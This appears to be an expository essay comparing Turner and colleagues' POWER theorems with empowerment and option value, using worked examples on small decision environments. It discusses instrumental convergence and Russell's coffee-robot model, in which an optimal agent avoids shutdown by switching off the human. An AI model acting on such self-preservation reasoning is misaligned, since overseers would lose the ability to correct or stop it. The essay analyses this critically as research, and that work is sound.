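# Formal power-seeking theorems compared with empowerment and option value

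## The claim about open options and the concepts it needs

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions serve many different goals. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which later writers usually date to 2021, the year of its conference version. The paper proves that in certain environments most reward functions (numerical stand-ins for goals) make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The consequence that drew most of the attention is that if shutdown closes off every option, then in those environments most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

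Economists have studied option value, the value of being able to choose later with more knowledge, since the 1960s. In 2005, researchers in artificial life introduced empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Their field studies living behaviour by building simulated organisms and robots. The study of power-seeking in AI came last, beginning with informal arguments in 2007 and 2008 and producing theorems by 2021.

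The theorems' contribution depends on whether the three traditions express one idea in three notations or disagree about which situations leave an agent better placed. If they disagree, it matters a good deal which tradition someone means when they say that "most goals" favour open options. Deciding which is true requires exact definitions, and it helps to know first what argument the theorems were supposed to settle.

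### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On his account, goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves. They will also protect their utility functions (the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their actions) from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptions, such as systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

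In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended this to goals in general and called the thesis instrumental convergence. He proposed that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates were self-preservation, preserving one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

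The argument for self-preservation starts with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make success more likely by acting later, if it is still around. That gives it a reason to stay around now, even if it places no value on its own survival. The argument requires only that the goal extends into the future and that the agent can help achieve it. The arguments for the other candidates are similar and have similar conditions. Bostrom grants, for instance, that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and digests part of its brain.

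Bostrom's list does not include keeping options open as a separate item, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) counts it among the aims proposed since. Tarsney suggests that many if not all of the proposed aims can be classed as power. Survival counts, for example, because a surviving agent has at least some power to pursue its goals, which it would lose if destroyed. Turner and colleagues also work in terms of power, which they understand as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it with a quantity called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals.

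In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims, the second inferred from the first. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue those things. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The theorems bear most directly on Goal Realization, since an optimal action is by definition one that serves the given goal as well as possible. Inferring Goal Pursuit takes a further premise about how closely real agents resemble optimisers of a single goal. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and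 that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Some AI researchers thought this line of thought projected human motives onto machines. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued this in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on September 26, 2019. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in the history of our own species, among often violent primates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way and had no need for one, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As further evidence,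 Zador and LeCun cited orangutans, which are intelligent and live largely solitary lives, and whose females do not seek dominance.

Bostrom had already insisted on much of this. The first part of his paper warns against anthropomorphism. An artificial mind, he wrote, could be far less human in its motives than a space alien, because the alien would at least have evolved. He also avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* describes Bostrom as counselling humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Turner and colleagues cite on the sceptical side, likewise treated the choice of ends and the choice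 of means as logically independent questions in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Both camps therefore agreed that intelligence does not bring goals with it, but they disagreed about what follows once an agent has any goal at all.

That came out when LeCun shared the article online and other researchers replied, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a toy model in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no survival instinct or desire for power.

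LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new terms later. He also argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win. Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that attacking humans is risky for a robot that is not omnipotent, since they may retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot has endless other ways to protect its off switch. Russell replied that he had only been talking about the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

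Russell seems to me to be right about his own model, at least if pressing the button costs next to nothing.

But a single model with a single goal shows only that such a case exists, not how common such cases are. LeCun's answers are mostly about which objectives people would choose to write, and Zador's are about what the environment would really be like. Turner, who was already working on a proof when the debate broke out, drew a similar lesson in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He thought the article made one good point: people choose the objective, so why must it be one that rewards power-seeking? He also thought everyone involved had missed the question they should have been debating: given a fixed environment and stated beliefs about the objective the agent may have, how probable is it that seeking power is optimal?

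### Markov decision processes

Russell's coffee robot and the theorems of Turner and colleagues are both set in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning.

An MDP has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation being modeled, and a set of actions. In each state the agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the possible next states, regardless of how the agent reached its current state. Turner and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent always knows which state it is in. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

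A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a factor between 0 and 1 by which reward one step later counts for less. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects in total

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.729, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so for γ = 1 Turner and colleagues compare policies by average reward per step. When γ is near 0, almost nothing beyond the next state matters.

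The value of a policy at a state is the total reward it collects on average from there. The optimal value of the state is the highest value any policy achieves there, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the optimal value at every state. All three depend on the reward function, so changing the rewards can make a different policy optimal even if the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same.

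A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave, because every action there leads back to it. Modellers often represent shutdown this way. After reaching a terminal state, the agent keeps collecting that state's reward at every step, and the reward need not be zero or low. Some reward functions give shutdown the highest reward of any state, and for those, going straight to shutdown can be optimal. Anyone who claims that most goals favour avoiding shutdown has to count these reward functions too.

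To do the counting, Turner and colleagues start from a rewardless MDP, which specifies the states, actions and transition probabilities but not the reward function. One of their illustrations is Pac-Man without the score. The maze and the ghosts behave as usual, and a ghost that catches the player sends the game to a terminal "game over" state. The reward function can be anything, and most of the possibilities have nothing to do with eating dots. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

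Treating a reward function as a goal is a modelling choice, and Turner later came to regard it as a misleading picture of trained AI systems. He wrote in a note added to his review that reward in training often works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system than like something the system aims at. This objection does not affect the proofs, which use a reward function only to define "optimal", but it does challenge using them to draw conclusions about trained AI systems.

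### The fork

One small environment is enough to compare the three traditions. An agent at a fork can go left or right. Left leads to a terminal state, L. Right leads to a junction, where the agent chooses between two other terminal states, A and B.

| Where the agent is | What it can do | Where that leads |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | Left | L |
| Fork | Right | Junction |
| Junction | First exit | A |
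| Junction | Second exit | B |
| L, A or B | Anything | The same state, for ever |

Every move succeeds with certainty and is irreversible. Only the final state's reward counts, so the fork and the junction contribute nothing, and it does not matter that L is one step away while A and B are two. This matches the average-reward case, γ = 1, because an agent that stays in its final state forever has an average reward equal to that state's reward. Three numbers therefore describe a goal in this environment, one each for L, A and B.

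Turner and colleagues work mainly with a similar but somewhat richer environment, in which the right-hand branch contains a copy of everything on the left and one more possibility. They call the general pattern "a fork in the road", where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. They suggest that such forks are reasonably common wherever some actions are irreversible. If L stands for shutdown, and A and B for two things an agent might do if it stays on, the fork is a simplified version of the case that worried Russell. It could also represent a firm's decision whether to sell a plot of land today or keep it and choose between two uses next year.

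At the fork, Turner and colleagues would ask how many assignments of the three rewards make going right optimal. A researcher working on empowerment would ask how many different final observations the agent can reliably bring about from the junction, compared with from L. An economist would ask what the agent might learn before it reaches the junction, and what it would pay to put off the choice until then.

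If an agent's reward function is fixed and known, and L has the highest reward, the optimal move is left. The extra exit on the right is then worth nothing to the agent.

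## Power as average optimal value

The extra exit does have value for an agent whose goal is still open, and for an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues measure that value with POWER. They treat power as the ability to achieve many goals, following what philosophers call the dispositional view. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, while a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals are harder to pursue. On the podcast AXRP, Turner cited the French word "pouvoir", which means both "to be able to" and "power", as a hint of this connection.

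In 2019, Turner published a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other, randomly generated goals. In one small test world, the agent could reach its target by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer route around it. The penalty was meant to make the agent take the longer route without anyone having to specify that the box mattered. Turner told AXRP that he had no formal explanation at the time for why random goals should track side effects that people care about, and that he wrote the power-seeking paper to find one.

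### From one goal to many

Turner and colleagues average a state's optimal value over a range of goals, represented by reward functions drawn at random from a probability distribution. They require the rewards to be bounded so that the average exists.

The agent in this calculation knows its reward function before it acts. For each draw it follows the policy that is best for that draw, and the averaging comes afterwards. Suppose the rewards of the fork's three terminal states are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent at the junction that had to pick an exit before learning its rewards would get 1/2 on average from A or from B, no better than at L. An agent that knows its rewards takes the better exit and gets more. (Economists value a menu by the same average of best choices when a person's later tastes are unknown.)

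### The two corrections

Average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At L it is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although L is the same dead end in both cases. Turner and colleagues correct both faults in their definition of POWER:

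POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution. If an optimal path runs from s through s₁, s₂ and so on, subtracting R(s) leaves γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … Dividing by γ makes the next reward count in full, and multiplying by 1 − γ then gives

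(1 − γ) × [R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …]

The weights on these rewards add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards themselves. When γ is near 0, POWER is roughly the expected reward of the best next state, and at γ = 1 it is the best long-run average reward. The formula can't be evaluated directly at γ = 0 or γ = 1, but Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ, which gives it a definite value at both.

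The subtraction removes only the reward for the current visit to s. If the agent stays in s or returns to it, the rewards for those later visits still count, so a terminal state has some POWER.

### Counting exits

At L, the agent collects R(L) at every later step, so the weighted average is R(L), and its mean over all reward functions is 1/2. From the junction, the agent goes to the better of A and B and stays there, so the weighted average is the larger of the two rewards. The probability that both rewards fall below some number x is x², so the mean of the larger one is 2/3. POWER is therefore 1/2 at L and 2/3 at the junction, whatever the discount rate.

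A junction with more exits works the same way. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves a formula for a class of environments in which POWER depends only on how many states the agent could be in at each future step. With k terminal exits that number is always k, so POWER is the mean of the largest of k uniform rewards, which is k/(k + 1).

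| Exits | POWER | Gain from the last exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |

A new exit raises the optimal value only when its reward is higher than all the others, which happens less often as the number of exits grows. The average gain from each new exit shrinks whenever the exits' rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, but how fast it shrinks depends on the distribution. If each exit had a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 otherwise, POWER would be 0.01 with one exit, 0.096 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred, and the tenth exit would add almost as much as the first.

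Unless γ is 1, POWER also depends on how far the agent is from its choices. Suppose the agent must walk down a corridor to reach the two-exit junction, with no choices on the way and a random reward at each step. Turner shows that POWER at the start of the corridor is a weighted average of the mean reward and the POWER at the end, where the POWER at the end has weight γ raised to the number of steps. For five steps and γ = 0.9, POWER is about 0.60 at the start, compared with 0.67 at the junction.

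Turner and colleagues calculate three values for their own, richer environment, which has a shutdown state and two rooms with two connected states each. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but it must return there immediately after each visit to the upper one.

| Where the agent is | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 | At γ = 1 |
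|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left room, lower state | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right room, lower state | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The formula for the left room reflects that restriction. On odd-numbered steps, the agent can collect the larger of the two rewards, which has a mean of 2/3. On even-numbered steps, it is in the lower state whichever policy it follows, and the mean reward is 1/2. POWER depends on how often the agent can occupy the state with the higher reward, so it distinguishes the two rooms, whereas a count of reachable states would not.

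### Limits, and moves the agent can undo

POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. The fork environment has five states, so with independent uniform rewards the limit is 5/6. The fork itself has a POWER of 3/4 at γ = 1, because the agent can settle in only three of the five states.

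At the other extreme, Turner proves that with independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER is never below the mean reward. For discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 and continuous reward distributions, a state has this minimum POWER only if it leaves the agent a single possible future. L and the shutdown state are both at the minimum, which is 1/2 rather than 0. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every reward would add 1 to the POWER of every state. It would therefore be a mistake to call the junction a third more powerful than L, although differences in POWER between states are informative.

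Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Turner's thesis extends this to γ = 1, where all states have the same POWER if every state can eventually reach every other.

If an agent can always earn back what it spends and spend what it earns, then at γ = 1 it has the same POWER whether it is rich or poor, which fits poorly with the idea that money is power. Wealth increases the agent's POWER only if the agent discounts future reward or if poverty can permanently close off some options. For very patient agents, differences in POWER come from steps they cannot undo.

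Turner proves that at γ = 1 an agent cannot gain POWER by moving to a state it was already certain to be able to reach. At the fork, going right lowers the agent's POWER from 3/4 to 2/3, and going left lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. An impatient agent (γ < 1) can gain POWER by moving, as it does when it walks down the corridor towards the junction. Any agent can gain POWER by luck if the outcome of a move is uncertain.

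Sampling gives good estimates of these averages, which nobody can work out by hand except in small environments. The procedure is to draw a reward function at random, solve for its optimal policy, record how well that policy does from the next step on, and repeat. By Turner's bound, about 740 draws are enough to come within 0.05 of the true POWER with 95% confidence when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Larger environments don't require more draws, but each draw takes longer to solve.

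### The choice of distribution

All the values so far are for independent, uniform rewards. Within fixed limits, this is the maximum-entropy distribution, so it includes the least information about the goal. Other distributions can reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that shutdown has the most POWER possible if the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 at shutdown and 0 everywhere else. On the fork, that distribution makes POWER 1 at L and 0 at the junction.

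L can also have more POWER than the junction in less extreme cases. If the rewards of A and B stay uniform between 0 and 1 but L's is uniform between 0.5 and 1, L's POWER is 0.75 and the junction's is 0.67. The junction's POWER also depends on the correlation between the rewards of A and B. If they always get the same reward, the second exit adds nothing, and the junction's POWER falls to 1/2.

The claim that the junction has more POWER than L depends on both the environment and the distribution over reward functions. With a single known reward function, POWER measures only how well the agent can do on that one goal, rather than across a range of goals. Turner and colleagues want to claim that shutdown has less POWER in some sense that doesn't depend on the choice of distribution, so they compare each distribution with the versions of it that swap rewards between states.

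Tarsney names their paper as the closest precedent for his own attempt to formalise power. He replaces rewards collected along the way with an arbitrary ranking of final outcomes, which the agent reaches through a finite tree of choices and chance events. He proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. POWER is a single number, so it ranks every pair of states once someone has chosen a distribution over reward functions. Tarsney's result suggests that some of those rankings depend more on the distribution than on the environment.

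### POWER-seeking actions

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing two actions, with no threshold that makes an action power-seeking in itself. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a next state with at least as much POWER. At the fork, with independent uniform rewards, going right seeks more POWER than going left because POWER is 2/3 on the right and 1/2 on the left. If a third path led to a room with four exits, going right would seek less POWER than taking that path, because the room's POWER would be 4/5.

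The definition also doesn't depend on why the agent acts. If an agent gets reward only at A and goes right to reach it, that move still counts as seeking more POWER than going left, even though B is worthless to the agent. An action can also seek more POWER when most goals favour the alternative, because POWER is an average and a minority of goals with large gains can raise it.

Thorstad objects that power in this sense is very different from the power that people fear. An agent has more of it when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and it is unsurprising that agents would want that. He writes that the results are equally compatible with an agent that wants to be as well placed as possible to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He is right about the definition, since POWER measures what one agent can bring about and includes other agents only as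 part of the environment. Whether gaining POWER takes anything from them depends on facts about the environment that POWER does not measure.

On the AXRP podcast, Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games with several agents whose payoffs always add up to the same constant. They defined a player's power as the best payoff that player could get given how the others actually play. Two bad chess players both have a great deal of power, since each could beat the other by playing perfectly. Their total power falls as both improve. In general, the players' total power equals the constant when each is playing a best reply to the others, and exceeds it otherwise.

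### Agents that cannot find the best policy

POWER is calculated from optimal policies, so it can credit an agent with abilities the agent lacks in practice, which is as odd as saying that a bad chess player has the power to play perfectly. Turner and colleagues raise this objection themselves with the example of a lottery. Some policy chooses the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win.

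The formal example begins at a state with 10^(10^10) available actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right there are three terminal states. One action leads to the first, one leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. However, an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right. That agent is better off on the left, where it can reach two terminal states, than on the right, where it can effectively reach only one.

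POWER can also be defined for an agent that may not act optimally. This definition uses a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows of. POWER is then computed with the value of that policy in place of the optimal value. If the function always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

At the starting state, with γ = 1 and uniform rewards, the new measure rises as the agent learns. An agent that knows nothing about its environment acts at random whatever its goal, and scores 1/2. Once it knows how to reach everything except the two rare states, it can take the best of three terminal states and scores 3/4. An agent that has solved the whole environment can take the best of all five and scores 5/6. The environment stays the same, so an agent can gain this kind of power by learning as well as by moving.

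The two measures can also be higher after opposite moves. For the agent that hasn't found the rare actions, the limited version of power is 2/3 if it goes left and 1/2 if it goes right, while ordinary POWER is higher if it goes right. The limited version is closer to what people mean when they say that someone has the power to do something. But calculating it requires a description of what the particular agent knows how to do, in addition to the environment and a distribution of goals.

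## Empowerment as the capacity to affect what one later observes

Empowerment depends on what an agent can do, what it can sense, and how its environment links its actions to what it later senses. Its definition doesn't involve goals, unlike that of POWER, which can only be calculated after choosing a distribution over goals.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a separate utility function for each machine and task, and they wanted one that would work before anyone had set a task. *Empowerment*, their second paper that year, adds a biological motive. One wrong action can kill an animal, and evolving populations are small, so death alone seems too sparse a signal to explain how well animals cope.

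They therefore looked for a quantity that is local, meaning that an individual can benefit from it without global knowledge of the world, and universal, meaning that one definition covers every species. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, but in each case having more gives the individual more options. Players of the board game Othello had found a similar quantity, "mobility", which is the number of moves open to a player and is worth increasing when all else is equal.

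Different actions can have the same result, and one action can have several, so counting the available actions is not generally enough to measure empowerment. The measure also depends on who observes the results, and Klyubin and colleagues chose the agent itself. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the effect, even indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

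### Mutual information and channel capacity

To measure perceived control, they borrowed from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study the sending of messages over unreliable channels. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum is over the possible outcomes s, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

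Now let A be an agent's action and S what it observes afterwards. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term is the average uncertainty about S that remains once A is known. Suppose an agent has two switches, each of which lights a different lamp. If it presses each switch half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light. Knowing which switch was pressed removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent always presses the same switch, there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is 0, although the agent has as much control as before.

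Channel capacity avoids this dependence on habit by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution of actions can produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

For the switches, C is 1 bit however the agent behaves. Capacity also has a causal direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric and can be high between two things that only share a cause. Capacity assumes that something can set A independently of everything else. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell.

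### From capacity to empowerment

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the environment, to its own sensors. In the version that Klyubin and colleagues use most, the agent picks a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out, and reads its sensor once at the end. The n-step empowerment of a starting state s is

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

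where Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last action.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one final observation, so the conditional entropy H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is the highest entropy that the final observation can have. This entropy is highest when all the observations the agent can bring about are equally likely. If there are m of them, empowerment is log₂ m.

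On the fork, suppose the sensor reports which state the agent is in.

| Start | Reachable in 1 step | 1-step empowerment | Reachable in 2 steps | 2-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0 bits | L | 0 bits |
| Junction | A, B | 1 bit | A, B | 1 bit |
| Fork | L, junction | 1 bit | L, A, B | 1.58 bits |

An agent that goes left ends up with 0 bits of empowerment, and an agent that goes right has 1 bit when it reaches the junction. Each doubling of the number of exits adds another bit. Unlike POWER, empowerment has a natural zero.

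The two-step value at the fork shows why the definition takes a maximum. Two of the four possible two-move sequences, those that begin with left, end at L. An agent that chose among the four at random would end at L half the time and at A and B a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it has to end in each of the three states equally often.

Noise lowers the figure. Suppose that each exit from the junction leads to the wrong terminal state 10% of the time. Choosing the exits equally often still makes A and B equally likely, so the entropy of the observation is 1 bit. Knowing which exit the agent chose now leaves some uncertainty:

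−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits. With a 1% error rate it would be 0.92 bits, and with a 25% error rate only 0.19. At 50%, the choice of exit has no effect on where the agent ends up, so empowerment is 0, even though the agent can still reach either state. At 100%, empowerment is 1 bit again, because an agent whose exits are reliably swapped has full control.

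An agent that gets the exit it wants nine times out of ten has lost almost half its empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that empowerment, like any channel capacity, describes what coding can achieve over many repeated uses. An agent that faced the noisy junction a thousand times could use its choices to send itself about 530 bits almost without error. An agent at the real fork chooses only once, with a 90% chance of getting the exit it wants.

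### Boxes, mazes and poles

The first experiment in the 2005 paper takes place on an infinite square grid. The agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For five steps that is 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could sense it.

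| Box | Does the agent sense it? | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes or no | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Pushable | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box puts up to three cells out of reach. A pushable box that the agent can sense gives it more to control, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The highest value, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 220 combinations of final positions. The formula was the same in every case and did not single out boxes. The agent can move the pushable box whether or not it senses it, so the whole gain in the last row comes from the sensor.

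The second experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 cells with internal walls. In five moves, the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst-placed cell and 46 from the best-placed one, so empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's empowerment with its average distance to every other cell. With a ten-step horizon, cells with more empowerment tended to be closer to the rest of the maze. This is useful if it generalises, because an agent can work out its empowerment from its immediate surroundings, whereas average distance depends on the whole maze. The review *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reports similar correlations in other simulated worlds but adds that nobody had even a partial account of when they hold. For example, the correlation fails in the box world when the agent is too far away to reach the box within its horizon.

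The 2005 paper also considers adding a predator to the maze. It suggests treating death as a condition in which every action has the same effect, which makes empowerment zero. An agent that seeks empowerment will then avoid the predator if the danger lies within its horizon. L has zero empowerment for the same reason, as does any shutdown state the agent cannot leave.

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues studied a standard control problem in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Each push applied a force of 10 newtons in either direction for 0.06 seconds. For each starting position, they simulated all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, recorded the pole's final angle in one of 101 bins, and calculated the capacity. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero because the pole would fall whatever the cart did. For a pole starting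 at rest, empowerment was highest when the pole was vertical.

A controller then used empowerment to steer the cart. At every step, it calculated the ten-step empowerment of the state each push would lead to and chose the push with the higher value. It balanced the pole, although nothing in the program referred to balancing and its lookahead was only eleven steps.

However, a pole leaning to one side and swinging quickly back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one. The controller could not push the pole into those states, so it balanced the pole instead. This behaviour could not have been predicted from the empowerment values alone, because it also depended on the rule for acting on them and the physics of the cart.

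### Horizon, sensors and feedback

Anyone who applies the definition must still make several choices, and Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon n the main free variable. Salge and colleagues show that it can be too short or too long. With a one-step horizon, an agent shut in a room whose walls are a step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a hundred-step horizon in the maze, the agent can reach every cell from any other, so all cells have the same empowerment and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful, all-knowing agent sees no difference between situations. The horizon is also a much sharper cutoff than the discount rate in POWER, since n-step empowerment depends only on the reading at step n.

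The later observation can span several time steps or cover only part of the state. Klyubin and colleagues allow it to be any function of what happens after the first action, such as the whole series of sensor readings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" matrix to select which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Choosing different parts can change which situations have the highest empowerment.

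The remaining choice is whether the agent may react to what it sees on the way. In the original definition, it must choose its whole sequence of actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. Suppose a lift takes the agent at random to one of two floors. On one floor the left door leads to A and the right door to B, and on the other floor they are reversed. If the agent senses only where it ends up and must choose a door in advance, its empowerment is 0, because either door leads to A half the time. An agent that can look at the floor number before choosing can reach whichever of the two it wants, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Policies in a Markov decision process respond to the current state, so POWER always includes this kind of control.

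Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation, though they mention an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback raised empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a closed-loop version of empowerment for a human who acts alongside a robot and sees the state after each step. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which sums over the steps how much the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already revealed. Over T steps with k actions available at each, the total is at most T log₂ k bits.

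### Calculating it

In a small deterministic world, calculating empowerment means counting the readings the agent can reach. With noise, researchers generally use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the best distribution of actions. It usually starts with all action sequences equally likely. For each sequence, it measures how much the resulting observations differ from the average over all sequences, then raises the probability of the more distinctive sequences. It repeats this until the capacity estimate stops changing.

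The number of action sequences is the main obstacle to computing empowerment. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. "Impoverished empowerment" keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their end points. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) instead estimates the deterministic count by sparse sampling.

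Without noise, the capacity can be infinite for continuous quantities such as angles and forces, because a real number can carry unlimited information. Sorting the values into bins makes the capacity finite but can make an agent's control appear to vary when it doesn't. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5, where a step can change the rounded value, than at 1.0, where it cannot.

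A faster method treats the effect of the actions as approximately linear and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The channel then splits into independent directions in which the agent can push the final state. Water-filling divides a limited budget of action strength among these directions, starting with the one in which a push has the most effect. In pendulum simulations described by Salge and colleagues, an empowerment-seeking controller with a small budget swings a motorised pendulum up and holds it there. With a large enough budget, the controller can leave the pendulum hanging, because a strong motor can reach all the relevant positions from the bottom.

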